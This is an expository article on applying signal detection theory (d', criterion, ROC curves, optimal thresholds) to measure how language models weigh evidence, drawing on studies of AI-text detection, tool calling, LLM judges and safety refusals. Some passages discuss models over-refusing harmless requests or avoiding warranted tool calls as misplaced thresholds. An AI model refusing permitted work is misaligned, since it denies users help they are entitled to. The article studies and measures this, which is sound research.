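# Discrimination and response bias in how language models weigh evidence

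## How signal detection theory separates discrimination from threshold

Signal detection theory is a mathematical theory of yes/no decisions under uncertainty. It grew out of radar engineering and the study of perception in the 1950s, and psychologists and physicians have since used it to describe how a judge turns imperfect evidence into a verdict. Researchers now apply it to language models. The theory uses separate numbers to measure two sources of error. A judge can fail to distinguish cases that deserve a yes from cases that deserve a no, or it can distinguish them well enough but require too little or too much evidence before saying yes.

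An ordinary test score combines the effects of discrimination and threshold. Suppose two language models take a test of 2,000 yes/no questions, half of which have yes as the right answer. Both models get 73.9% right. Model A says yes to 500 of the 1,000 questions where it should and to only 23 of those where it should not. Model B says yes to 739 questions where it should and to 261 where it should not. Model A separates the two kinds of question well but says yes too rarely, and a lower threshold would raise its score to 84.1% without any new knowledge. Model B's threshold is already in the best place, and lowering it by the same amount would reduce the score to 65.4%. Model B can improve only with better evidence or better use of the evidence it has.

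### Two bell curves and a cut-off

The reasoning behind these numbers starts from the idea that evidence is noisy. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of a foggy street at night where someone may or may not be approaching. The brain combines a sound like footsteps, a trace of perfume and a vague outline into a single number, the strength of the evidence that a person is there. That number varies even when the facts do not, because the fog shifts and nerves respond differently to the same scene each time.

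In signal detection theory, every case that calls for a yes/no decision is either signal, where yes is right, or noise, where no is right. Both terms come from radar. Each case has a position on an evidence axis. The positions of many noise cases form a bell curve, and those of many signal cases form a second bell curve further to the right. The standard version simplifies by giving both curves the same spread, but Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found unequal spreads in all three language models tested.

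Discrimination, written d' and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the two peaks in units of the curves' standard deviation. At d' = 0 the curves coincide and the evidence is useless. Many papers call this quantity "sensitivity", which can be confusing because in medicine and machine learning that word means the share of signal cases that get a yes.

The judge also needs a cut-off on the axis, above which it says yes and below which it says no. This is the threshold, or criterion, written c. Its zero point lies midway between the peaks, where the curves cross and a piece of evidence is equally likely under signal and noise. A positive c means fewer yes answers than the midpoint would give, a negative c means more, and any distance from the midpoint counts as response bias. Every decision then has one of four outcomes:

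| | Judge says yes | Judge says no |
|---|---|---|
| Signal case | Hit | Miss |
| Noise case | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate H and the false-alarm rate FA together determine the rates in all four cells. If 84% of signal cases are hits, the other 16% must be misses, and the same holds for the noise row. Both rates are needed. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the example of a person who studies 25 faces, sees the same 25 again and says "yes, I saw this one" every time. The score is perfect, but someone with complete amnesia and a habit of saying yes would match it. Only a test that mixes new faces with the old ones can distinguish the two people.

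With the midpoint as zero, the signal curve has its centre at d'/2 and the noise curve at −d'/2. The two rates are the portions of each curve that lie beyond the threshold:

H = Φ(d'/2 − c)

FA = Φ(−d'/2 − c)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that lies to the left of x. Model A has d' = 2 and c = 1, so its hit rate is Φ(0), or 50%, and its false-alarm rate is Φ(−2), or 2.3%. Model B has d' = 1.28 and c = 0, so its hit rate is Φ(0.64), or 73.9%, and its false-alarm rate is Φ(−0.64), or 26.1%. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same two equations to model people's answers in a recognition memory task.

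### From two rates to d' and c

In practice a researcher sees only the rates and has to work backwards. The tool for this is z, the inverse of Φ. It takes a share and returns the point on the standard bell curve that has that share to its left, so z(50%) = 0, z(84.1%) = 1 and z(2.3%) = −2. Applying z to the two equations above gives z(H) = d'/2 − c and z(FA) = −d'/2 − c. Subtract one from the other and c drops out; add them and d' drops out. What remains are the two standard formulas:

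d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −[z(H) + z(FA)] / 2

For Model A, z(50%) is 0 and z(2.3%) is −2.00. Its d' is 0 − (−2.00) = 2.00, and its c is −(0 − 2.00)/2 = 1.00. For Model B, z(73.9%) is 0.64 and z(26.1%) is −0.64, so d' is 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28 and c is −(0.64 − 0.64)/2 = 0.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 50.0% | 73.9% |
| False-alarm rate | 2.3% | 26.1% |
| Correct on the balanced test | 73.9% | 73.9% |
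| d' | 2.00 | 1.28 |
| c | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Percent correct understates the gap between the models because it weights every percentage point equally. The same change in a rate moves z, the rate's position on a bell curve, much further near 0% or 100% than near 50%. Cutting false alarms from 2.3% to 0.1% moves z by more than 1, while a change of the same size around 50% moves it by about 0.06. Model A's very low false-alarm rate is therefore strong evidence of good discrimination, even though it raises percent correct only slightly.

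Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate, a common correction, doesn't help either, because the difference is 48 percentage points for both models. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists this corrected hit rate, along with percent correct and the raw hit rate, among the measures that mix discrimination with response bias.

Wixted works through the reverse case, in which scores differ but discrimination is the same. One participant in a memory test recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly accepts 16% of the new ones. Another recognises 98% of the old faces but wrongly accepts half of the new ones. Their scores are 84% and 74%, but both have a d' of 2, so their memories are equally good. The second participant scores lower because of a threshold of −1, which is equal in size and opposite in sign to Model A's.

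### Sliding along a curve or moving to a higher one

Suppose a new instruction tells Model A to say yes at the slightest sign, and suppose it moves the threshold and nothing else. Hits go up, and false alarms go up with them. A graph of hit rate against false-alarm rate for every possible threshold is the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. A strict judge sits near the lower left corner of the graph, where both rates are close to zero, and a lenient one near the upper right, where both are close to 100%. Under the two-bell-curve model the curve has the equation

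H = Φ(z(FA) + d')

A judge's ROC curve, which plots its hit rate against its false-alarm rate, depends on d' and not on the threshold c. Changing c moves the judge along its curve, and only raising d' moves it to a higher one. At d' = 0 the curve is the diagonal, where the judge says yes equally often to signal and noise cases. As d' grows, the curve bows towards the corner that represents perfect performance. Model A would catch more signal cases than Model B at any false-alarm rate they shared. If Model A relaxed its threshold until it matched Model B's false-alarm rate of 26.1%, it would catch 91% of signal cases, compared with Model B's 74%. If Model B instead tightened its threshold to match Model A's rate of 2.3%, it would catch 24%, compared with Model A's 50%.

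Experimenters can trace a person's ROC curve by repeating the test with instructions to be stricter or looser, or by asking for confidence ratings. Landy describes a five-point scale from "sure it is absent" to "sure it is present". Counting only the top rating as yes gives one point on the curve, counting the top two gives the next, and so on, for a total of four points from a single session.

The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is a single number that does not depend on the threshold. It equals the chance that a random signal case has stronger evidence than a random noise case, which Landy calls a "useful, important and fairly unobvious fact". This follows from dividing the area into thin horizontal strips, each running from the curve to the right-hand edge of the graph. A strip's height is the small share of signal cases that lie at a particular threshold. Its length is the share of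 noise cases below that threshold, or one minus the false-alarm rate. Height times length is therefore the chance that a random signal case lies at that threshold and a random noise case lies below it. Adding up the strips gives the total chance that a signal case has stronger evidence than a noise case.

With bell curves of equal width, the AUC is Φ(d'/√2), because the difference between one draw from each curve has a mean of d' and a standard deviation of √2. The AUC is therefore 0.92 for Model A and 0.82 for Model B. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. An AUC below 0.5 means that noise cases tend to look more like signal than signal cases do, which the placement of the threshold cannot cause.

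In a rival family of theories, evidence is all or nothing rather than drawn from bell curves, and the observer either detects the signal or guesses. The ROC then consists of straight lines, and psychologists have argued for decades over which shape fits their data. Wixted points out that people report many levels of confidence, which fits a continuous axis better than a two-state one. The dispute affects the AUC less than d', because the AUC does not assume any particular shape for the two distributions.

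### Where the threshold ought to be

On a balanced test where both kinds of error are equally bad, c = 0 maximizes accuracy, so Model A's c = 1 is a defect. It may not be a defect if the test is unbalanced or one kind of error is worse than the other.

Take a case with evidence x. Saying yes risks a false alarm and saying no risks a miss, so yes is the better answer when

P(signal given x) × cost of a miss > P(noise given x) × cost of a false alarm

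where each cost includes whatever reward the right answer would have brought. By Bayes' rule, the odds of signal given x are the prior odds (how common signals are to begin with) times the likelihood ratio (the height of the signal curve at x divided by the height of the noise curve there). Rearranged, the rule is to say yes when the likelihood ratio exceeds

β = [P(noise) / P(signal)] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

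For two equal bell curves centred on d'/2 and −d'/2, the likelihood ratio at x works out to e raised to the power d' × x. Taking logarithms turns the rule into d' × x > ln β, and the best threshold is

c = ln(β) / d'

Landy reaches the same result but measures the threshold from the centre of the noise curve, which adds d'/2 to the formula. Stanislaw and Todorov give a worked example with d' = 2 and a threshold at c = −0.5. At that threshold, the signal curve has a height of 0.1295 and the noise curve 0.3521. Their ratio is 0.37, and its natural logarithm is −1.00. Dividing by d' gives −0.5, which matches c.

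Suppose instead that only 10% of cases are signals, both kinds of error are equally bad, and the judge's d' is 2. The prior odds of noise are 9 to 1, so β = 9, ln β = 2.20 and the best c is 1.10. Among 1,000 cases, 100 are signals. A judge at the neutral point catches 84 of them and raises about 143 false alarms, making 159 errors. At c = 1.10 the judge catches only 46 but raises just 16 false alarms, making 70 errors. Accuracy is 84.1% for the neutral judge and 93.0% for the strict one. Model A's c of 1, which lowered its accuracy by ten percentage points on the balanced test, would be nearly ideal here.

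The harms of misses and false alarms enter the formula in the same way as base rates, and the two factors can shift the best threshold in opposite directions. If a miss in this example did nine times the harm of a false alarm, β would be 1 and the best threshold would return to the midpoint. For Landy's airport baggage screeners, the extreme rarity of bombs favors a strict threshold, but the catastrophic harm of missing one favors a lenient threshold.

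Poor discrimination also moves the best threshold further from neutral, because ln β is divided by d'. If 10% of cases are signals and both kinds of error are equally bad, Model B's best threshold is c = 1.72. When evidence is weak and signals are rare, the best answer depends mostly on the base rate. At this threshold, Model B would catch only 14% of signals and be right 90.6% of the time, compared with 90% for a judge that always says no.

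*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the formula to people who check AI-assisted work for unsupported statements. Correcting such a statement counts as a hit, and altering a true one counts as a false alarm. A checker who relies too heavily on the AI demands more evidence of error than the stakes justify before correcting anything, and a reflexively suspicious checker demands too little. Calling either of them biased in a blameworthy sense requires knowing how common errors are and how much harm they do, in addition to the value of c.

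Landy reports that when base rates or payoffs become unequal, people typically shift their thresholds in the right direction but by less than the formula prescribes. Psychologists call this conservatism. One explanation is that people work with distorted probabilities. Another is that they behave optimally for noise that does not follow a bell curve.

### From radar to language models

The idea that sensations vary randomly around a true value goes back to Gustav Fechner, who in 1860 used it to explain why people sometimes judge the lighter of two weights to be the heavier. The decision theory came from engineering. In *The theory of signal detectability*, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) considered an observer who watches a changing voltage and must decide whether it is noise alone or a signal plus noise. They derived the best possible receiver for several such problems. Peterson and Birdsall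 worked in the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan, where colleagues applied the mathematics to human hearing and sight (Acoustics Today, 2021). A listener in a laboratory had the same problem as a radar operator, who had to decide whether a blip on the screen was a plane or nothing.

*The human use of information* (Tanner and Swets, 1954) reported two vision experiments in which observers tended towards the behaviour that maximises their expected gain. David Green and John Swets set out the full theory in *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966), still the standard reference. The Association for Psychological Science's award profile *John Swets* credits Swets with bringing the method into medical diagnostics as well. In 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America had noted with some alarm that radiologists disagreed about the same X-rays,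 and it turned out that this was partly because they used different thresholds. Stanislaw and Todorov also give the example of juries, where the wording of the instruction on reasonable doubt affects how willing jurors are to convict but not how well they tell the guilty from the innocent.

Researchers can't directly observe where a case falls on a human judge's evidence axis, since only the juror knows how guilty the defendant seems. Language models allow a more direct measurement. Given a prompt, a model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. If the prompt ends in a yes/no question, researchers can read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and take the natural logarithm of their ratio, called the log-odds. A model that gives "yes" 60% and "no" 30% has log-odds of ln 2, or 0.69. Reversing the percentages gives −0.69, and log-odds of zero mean the two words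 are equally likely. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used log-odds to measure how strongly models leaned towards calling a German text AI-written or human. Because log-odds are graded, researchers can use them to rank texts and calculate an AUC even when a model gives the same answer to nearly all of them.

Log-odds also make Bayes' rule additive. Each piece of evidence changes the log-odds by an amount called its weight, and the base rate adds a fixed amount. Laubrock uses this to construct a benchmark. If the share of AI-written texts stated in a prompt changes from 20% to 80%, an ideal judge's log-odds rise by ln 16, or 2.77, for every text. The order of the texts and the AUC stay the same, and only the threshold moves. The benchmark is idealised because it treats log-odds as genuine probabilities of being right. How well a model's stated probabilities match the facts is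 a separate question, called calibration.

In many experiments, researchers try to move a model's threshold through the system prompt, which comes before the user's message and sets the model's role or rules. It can be as short as "You evaluate statements.", which Laubrock used for true/false questions, or as long as a full policy on what to refuse. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) treats unsafe requests as the signal and refusal as the "yes" response, so refusing an unsafe request is a hit and refusing a harmless one is a false alarm. A lower c means the model refuses more readily.

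Other experiments compare a model before and after part of its training. Developers first train a base model to predict the next word on a large amount of text, so it continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example dialogues. Later stages reward it for answers that people or other AI systems prefer, or for answers that a program can check. For a few models, developers have published a copy from each stage. OLMo 2, one of six base models in Laubrock's study, has four versions: the base model and one each after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and a last round of reinforcement learning. Laubrock gave the base and post-trained versions the same plain prompt, so that a difference in d' would reflect the training and not the chat format that assistants normally use.

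## How to measure a language model's discrimination and threshold

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version requires measuring d' and c for each. Both depend partly on choices the experimenter makes before the test: which cases are signal, which responses count as yes, what form the answers take, and which items are included.

### What counts as signal and what counts as yes

Laubrock treated AI-written texts as signal and the answer "AI" as yes. Swapping both labels, so that human texts are signal and "human" means yes, would leave d' unchanged and reverse the sign of c. Readers therefore need to know which response counts as yes to interpret the sign of c. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) has language models check recommendations, with mistaken recommendations as the signal and rejection as the yes response. A positive c there means the model is biased toward accepting recommendations,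 whereas in a study of tool use where calling the tool is yes, it means the model is biased against calling the tool.

A hit can also be accidental, because a checker that readily rejects recommendations will reject many mistaken ones without identifying the mistake. *Beyond Accuracy* therefore records separately whether the reason given for a rejection names the requirement that the recommendation violated.

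When a task allows more than two responses, researchers must also decide which ones count as yes. When2Call, a benchmark for tool use, offers a model four replies: call a tool, ask for missing information, say that no tool can help, or answer directly. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) count the tool call as yes and the other three replies as no, and note that this adds an offset to c. A model that picked among the four at random would call the tool 25% of the time, whether or not a call was the right reply. Its d' would be 0, correctly indicating no discrimination, but its c would be 0.67, which looks like reluctance to call the tool but comes only from the number of options.

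### Four forms of answer

In the simplest design, the model answers yes or no, and the researcher records one hit rate and one false-alarm rate. Those two rates give d' and c only if the two bell curves are equally wide, and a single pair of rates can't show whether they are. The design also fails when a model gives the same answer to almost every item. With the plain prompt, the models Laubrock tested gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts in 23 of 36 conditions.

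Log-odds avoid this second problem. Laubrock calculated the AUC from them and converted it with d' = √2 × z(AUC), the reverse of the formula in the previous section. Log-odds of zero serve as the model's threshold, so c can still be calculated. The method works only if the model is choosing between the two answer words. Laubrock added up the probabilities of each word's different spellings and left a condition out of the statistical comparisons if the two answers together received less than 30% of the probability.

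When a developer does not reveal a model's probabilities, researchers can use confidence ratings instead. But Kornbrot (2005) notes in *Signal Detection Theory, the Approach of Choice* that measures of discrimination based on ratings generally vary somewhat with the rating at which they are calculated.

In a forced-choice test, the judge sees a signal item and a noise item together and must pick the signal. A general reluctance to say yes therefore cannot affect the result. If the judge has no preference for either position, the share of correct choices equals the AUC. However, forced choice does not measure how readily the judge would say yes to an item on its own, which is often the behaviour that matters in use.

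The remaining design varies the strength of the evidence and plots the share of yes answers against it. The resulting S-shaped curve is a psychometric function. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) gives its usual form:

p(t) = γ + (1 − γ − κ) × F(t; α, β)

Here p(t) is the chance of a yes at strength t, and F is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The threshold α sets where the curve rises and β sets how gradually, so a small β means good discrimination. The model still answers yes at the guess rate γ however weak the evidence gets, and still answers no at the lapse rate κ however strong it gets.

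*Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) fits such curves to the answers of models that accept images. The models received patterns at different contrast levels, ten times per condition, and answered whether they could detect a pattern. Like any yes/no test, this one also needs noise cases, which here would be blank images.

Slopes are comparable only when evidence strength is measured on the same scale. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) reports fitted slopes of 22 for judging contrast and 56 for judging shape, but accuracy is higher for contrast (90%) than for shape (80%). The steeper slope can go with lower accuracy because the units of contrast and shape are unrelated.

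Leaving out γ and κ can also give a misleading threshold. Suppose a model answers yes to 15% of cases on the noise side of the boundary and 45% on the signal side, regardless of strength. A curve that must rise from 0 to 1 will place the threshold far out on the signal side, which wrongly suggests that stronger evidence would make the model answer yes more often. Dong and colleagues, who calculated the strength of the evidence by rule, had this problem. In 9 of 21 models the yes-rate never reached one half, so the threshold came from the shape of the fitted curve rather than from the data. They use these values only to compare signs and ranks.

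### Where the noise comes from

A human observer shown the same faint light twice may see it once and miss it once. A language model run without sampling picks the most probable word every time, so it repeats its answer to the same prompt. Tiny numerical differences remain. Laubrock's log-odds, for example, differed by up to 0.10 between two types of graphics processor. Almost all the spread in the two bell curves therefore comes from differences between items, because the model scores some AI-written texts as more AI-written than others.

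A d' value therefore describes a model on a particular test set, not the model in general. With the same plain prompt, the base version of Gemma 3 12B had a d' of 1.64 on textbook summaries and −0.02 on newspaper segments.

Other statistics have the same weakness, some more severely. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-point checklists and calculated a standard reliability coefficient, which measures how consistently the checklist points rank the answers. The coefficient was almost the same for the model's verdicts (0.522) as for the correct ones (0.523), so it did not reflect the model's errors. In simulations with the error rate fixed at 4.72%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how the test was built. Unlike this coefficient, d' does reflect errors, because it compares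 the model's answers with the correct ones, but it also depends on the make-up of the test.

Zhu's remedy is to vary the wording of the instruction. Even a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt may answer differently when the question is rephrased, and that variation comes from the model rather than the items. This variation also affects d'. Kornbrot notes that variation in the threshold adds to variation in the evidence, and that a simple yes/no experiment can't separate the two. If the evidence has a standard deviation of 1 and the true d' is 2, but the threshold also varies with a standard deviation of 1, the total standard deviation is √2 and the measured d' falls to 1.41.

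The formulas for d' and c do not include the share of signal items in the test, because the hit rate uses only signal items and the false-alarm rate only noise items. Laubrock could therefore use 239 AI-written chat messages and 61 human ones. Telling the model the share can move its threshold, but that is an effect of the prompt.

Item difficulty affects both d' and c. Suppose a judge says yes to any evidence above 1, on a test where noise items centre on 0 and signal items on 2. The hit rate is 84.1%, the false-alarm rate is 15.9%, d' is 2 and c is 0. If subtler signal items that centre on 1 replace the originals, the hit rate drops to 50% and the false-alarm rate stays the same, so d' is 1 and c is 0.5. The judge's rule is the same, but c now makes it look stricter because c is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, which has moved from 1 to 0.5. A c of 0.5 on one benchmark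 and 0 on another therefore does not show that a model is more cautious on the first.

### A preference for a word or a position

Some models lean towards the word "no" whatever the question. In a test where yes means acting, this looks the same as demanding strong evidence before acting. Psychologists expose such habits by asking the same question both ways round. Dong and colleagues asked whether using a tool in a described situation was "a wise choice", and then, in one of three reversed wordings, whether it was "a mistake". In the reversed version "no" favours using the tool. After recoding, a model that responds only to the content has the same threshold in both versions, while a preference for "no" raises the threshold in the original and lowers it in the reversal:

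original threshold = τ + b

reversed threshold = τ − b

The evidence the model requires, τ, is half the sum of the two thresholds, and its bias toward "no", b, is half the difference. For Qwen3-14B the original threshold was 2.62 on a scale of evidence from −3 to 3. Its τ was 2.04 and its b was 0.58, so most of its caution came from the evidence it required. Three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B said yes to only 15–20% of the original questions and, with one exception, to only 9–26% of the reversed ones. Their b was between 3 and 4 and their τ was between −1 and 1, so their apparent reluctance to act was a bias toward the word "no". The other twelve models tested were still cautious when b was removed.

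The split assumes that the preference is equally strong in both versions and that the model understands the reversal. The second assumption can fail. Laubrock found that several base models were poor at judging whether statements containing "not" were true. If d' drops under the reversed wording, this suggests that the model has misread the question, in which case b means little.

The order of the options matters too. When Laubrock asked the base version of OLMo 2 about short chat messages, the model answered "AI" for 89% of them with the options in one order and for none with the order reversed. Averaging the log-odds over both orders cancels the effect, but the resulting c is an average, not the threshold for any prompt a user would send.

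When a model compares two answers, a preference for one position can look like a judgment of quality. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, built 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same list of requirements, and showed each pair in both orders. Llama-3.1-8B named a winner every time. In 58 of the pairs it chose the same position in both orders, so the answer that won in one order lost in the other. It chose the same answer both times in only 2 pairs. Showing each pair in a single order would have produced 60 preferences and no way to tell whether they came from the answers or their positions.

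### Hit rates near 100%

The function z goes to infinity as a rate approaches 100%, so a model that makes no mistakes on signal items has no defined d'. The usual repair, the log-linear correction, adds half a case to the count of yes answers and a whole case to the total:

H = (hits + ½) / (signal cases + 1)

The same correction applies to the false-alarm rate. It keeps d' finite but caps it at a value that depends on the size of the test. A model that makes no errors gets a d' of 3.38 with 10 signal and 10 noise cases, and 5.16 with 100 of each. Measures based on the AUC are also capped, in Laubrock's study at 3.64 for 100 pairs of statements and 4.54 for 748 pairs. Two models with perfect scores will therefore appear to differ in discrimination if their tests differ in size. Two models that reach the same cap may also differ in discrimination even though their scores are identical.

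When the classes differ in size, the correction can even produce a nonzero d' for a model whose answers don't distinguish between them. If a model answers "human" to all 239 AI-written and 61 human messages, its corrected hit rate is 0.5/240, its corrected false-alarm rate is 0.5/62, and its d' is −0.46. Ranking the texts by log-odds avoids this problem.

When the hit rate is just below 100%, d' can be calculated, but a small change in the number of hits can shift it a lot. *Beyond Accuracy* describes a checker that rejects 99% of mistaken recommendations and 58% of correct ones. Its d' is 2.12 and its c is −1.26, so it discriminates fairly well but rejects far too readily. On a test with 100 mistaken recommendations, one fewer hit would lower its d' to 1.85.

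Cacioli's forced-choice test, with four options per question, produced a ceiling effect. Llama-3-8B-Instruct chose correctly 97.5% of the time (d' = 3.31) and Mistral-7B-Instruct 94.5% (d' = 2.85). Because accuracy was so high, the planned comparison with other measures was inconclusive. Cacioli recommends making the wrong options harder to rule out until accuracy falls to between 70% and 85%.

### Unequal spread

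Researchers can check the assumption of equal spread by plotting z(H) against z(FA) for several thresholds, which gives the z-ROC. If signal and noise both follow bell curves, the plot is a straight line. Its slope s is the noise's spread divided by the signal's, so equal spreads give a slope of 1. Cacioli treated a model's correct answers to factual questions as signal and its wrong answers as noise, and used the average log-probability of the answer's words as evidence. The slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions. At the standard sampling setting it was 0.54 to 0.63 for the two post-trained models and 0.78 to 0.84 for the base model, compared with about 0.80 in studies of human memory.

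With a slope that far from 1, moving the threshold changes d'. Suppose the noise curve has a spread of 1, the signal curve is centred 2 units higher, and the slope is 0.6, which gives the signal curve a spread of 1.67. With the threshold at the centre of the noise curve, the hit rate is 88.5%, the false-alarm rate is 50% and d' is 1.2. With the threshold at the centre of the signal curve, the hit rate is 50%, the false-alarm rate is 2.3% and d' is 2.0. An experimenter who had moved the threshold by asking the model to be stricter would wrongly conclude that its discrimination had improved by two thirds, when the curves had not changed.

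A measure called d_a corrects for the slope:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(FA)]

It is 1.46 at both thresholds. (Cacioli prints the formula with s multiplying z(H), but the threshold cancels only if s multiplies z(FA).) The correction needs several points on the ROC curve, which a plain yes/no experiment can't supply. The correction also depends on how the researcher divides the evidence into levels. For Mistral, levels of equal width gave d_a between 1.68 and 2.15, and levels with equal numbers of cases gave 1.45 to 1.59, though the AUC hardly changed.

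### Pooling

Combining data from conditions with different thresholds lowers d' even if discrimination is the same in all of them. Suppose a model has a d' of 2 throughout, but is strict on half of the questions and lenient on the other half:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict half | 50.0% | 2.3% | 2.00 | +1.00 |
| Lenient half | 97.7% | 50.0% | 2.00 | −1.00 |
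| Pooled | 73.9% | 26.1% | 1.28 | 0.00 |

The pooled figures match those of Model B from the previous section, which has weak evidence and a perfectly placed threshold, whereas the real model has good evidence and two badly placed thresholds. Using log-odds helps only slightly, because pooling them across the halves reduces the AUC from 0.92 to 0.84, which corresponds to a d' of 1.38. Calculating d' in each half and then averaging gives the correct d', but an average c of 0 would still hide the misplaced thresholds.

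Pooling can also inflate d'. If all the signal items came from the lenient half and all the noise items from the strict half, the hit rate would be 97.7%, the false-alarm rate would be 2.3% and d' would be 4. This could happen if a benchmark's unsafe requests are all about weapons, its harmless requests are all about cooking, and the model refuses more readily when the topic is weapons.

Usami and colleagues found an error of this kind in their own earlier figures. They had given models pairs of identical answers, where any preference is a false alarm. Llama-3.1-8B named a winner in 80 of 120 pairs (67%). In all 80, the answers were empty or contained only spaces, and the model never named a winner in the 40 pairs with ordinary text.

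### Stronger evidence or a lower requirement

Even with a perfect measurement of c, we cannot tell whether a judge has lowered the threshold or sees the evidence as stronger than it is by a constant amount. Suppose a judge says yes when the evidence x exceeds a threshold t. If something adds a constant k to the evidence in every case, the judge says yes when x + k > t, which is the same as x > t − k. A judge who sees the evidence correctly but has lowered the threshold by k would give exactly the same answers, and so have the same hits and false alarms.

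*Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases* (Witt, Taylor and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer when the tails at its ends point outwards. An imaginary observer sorts lines of 5 cm and 7 cm into short and long, with a threshold at 6 cm. If outward tails make every line look 0.8 cm longer, the lines appear on average as 5.8 cm and 7.8 cm. With a spread of 1.2 cm around those averages, the observer calls 93% of the long lines and 43% of the short ones "long". An observer who sees the lengths correctly on average but calls anything above 5.2 cm "long" has the same two rates, so d' is 1.67 and c is −0.67 in both cases. An effect on c alone can therefore be perceptual, although several published studies that found one had concluded that it couldn't be.

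The equivalence is exact only when the illusion adds the same length to every line. An illusion that lengthened every line by 13% would also raise d', because it would widen the gap between the two kinds of line from 2 cm to 2.26 cm. Witt and colleagues also describe an exception for experiments whose noise trials contain no stimulus. An illusion can then affect only the signal trials, so it changes d', and a change in c reflects the decision. Language models rarely face such trials, because even a harmless request is a stimulus. A prompt that makes dangerous requests look more dangerous will probably do the same to harmless ones.

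Psychologists have looked for tasks that separate the two explanations. In *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience*, the Müller-Lyer illusion, unequal rewards and unequal base rates all shifted people's choices between "long" and "short". When the same people reproduced the line's length, only the illusion had an effect. A comparable test might require a language model to estimate a quantity instead of giving a verdict, though its estimates could have their own biases.

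A fixed scale of evidence, like the one Dong and colleagues calculated by rule, makes thresholds comparable between models because zero means the same thing for all of them. It doesn't show why a threshold is high. A model that underrates every action's helpfulness by one step will produce the same curve as a model that rates helpfulness correctly but requires one more step of it. Reversed wordings remove the preference for an answer word, but the remaining threshold, τ, still doesn't separate these two causes.

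Researchers may learn more from internal measurements, which let them examine the evidence before it becomes an answer. Laubrock copied internal states from one version of a model into another while it processed a prompt, a method called activation patching. In the middle layer of the base version of Apertus, replacing the states at the words of the text left d' at 0.43, while replacing those at the words of the question lowered it to −0.42. This shows where in the prompt a difference between the versions lies. But d' alone doesn't show whether a constant added at the question is extra evidence or a lower threshold.

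Probes have a similar gap. Laubrock trained probes on one version of a model and tested them on the other, and they lost little accuracy at the words of the text. But the procedure first subtracted each version's average activation from its activations, which removes the constant shift at issue here. A better test would apply a probe unchanged before and after a manipulation and check whether its readings move by the same amount for signal and noise. That test would be informative only if the model's answer uses the feature the probe reads.

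A model may refuse too often because it overestimates danger or because its threshold for refusing is low. Subtracting a constant from the log-odds corrects either problem, so someone who only wants fewer errors doesn't need to know the cause. Knowing the cause helps predict what the model will do on other tasks. A model that overestimates danger should also give risk ratings that are too high, while a model that only has a low threshold for refusing may not.

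### What a study should report

Many studies claim that a prompt or training method moved the threshold without changing discrimination. Failing to find a significant change in d' is weak evidence that discrimination stayed the same, because estimates of d' can be imprecise. With 100 signal and 100 noise cases, a d' of 2 at the neutral point has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.42. Usami and colleagues therefore call for an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any change larger than a limit chosen in advance. In one of their experiments, a stricter prompt stopped Qwen2.5-32B from picking a winner between equally good answers, but also cut its correct choices between slightly unequal answers from 94% to 50%. This is consistent with a stricter threshold, but they decline to conclude that discrimination was unchanged.

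A reader can check most of the problems above if a study gives:

- the definition of signal and of yes, with the full wording of the prompt
- the number of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections in each condition, before any pooling or correction
- the AUC and the z-ROC slope alongside d' and c, wherever graded evidence is available
- the correction for extreme rates and the highest d' that the test allows
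- results for both orders of the options and for a reversed wording
- the source and difficulty of the items, since d' and c depend on them
- margins of error that treat related items, such as several texts on one topic, as a group
- an equivalence test for any claim that d' stayed the same

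## Whether models give relevant evidence more weight than irrelevant evidence

The numbers d' and c describe verdicts on whole cases, but a verdict often rests on several pieces of evidence. The weight of evidence measures each piece's contribution as the change in a judge's log-odds when the judge sees it. For an ideal judge, this change equals the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good introduced a unit for the weight of evidence, the deciban, and Good set out the theory in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950).

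weight in decibans = 10 × log₁₀(odds after / odds before)

Suppose a model gives a 50% probability to the claim that a drug makes a certain gene more active. It then reads that the drug did so in another type of cell, and raises the probability to 80%. The odds have risen from 1:1 to 4:1, so the finding had a weight of 10 × log₁₀ 4, or 6.0 decibans. If a second finding raises the probability from 80% to 90%, the odds rise from 4:1 to 9:1 and the weight is 3.5 decibans. A rise from 50% to 60% is also ten percentage points, but it takes only 1.8 decibans. One unit of log-odds on the natural-logarithm scale equals 4.34 decibans.

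For irrelevant evidence, the signal and noise curves are identical, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the ideal weight is 0, regardless of the evidence's content.

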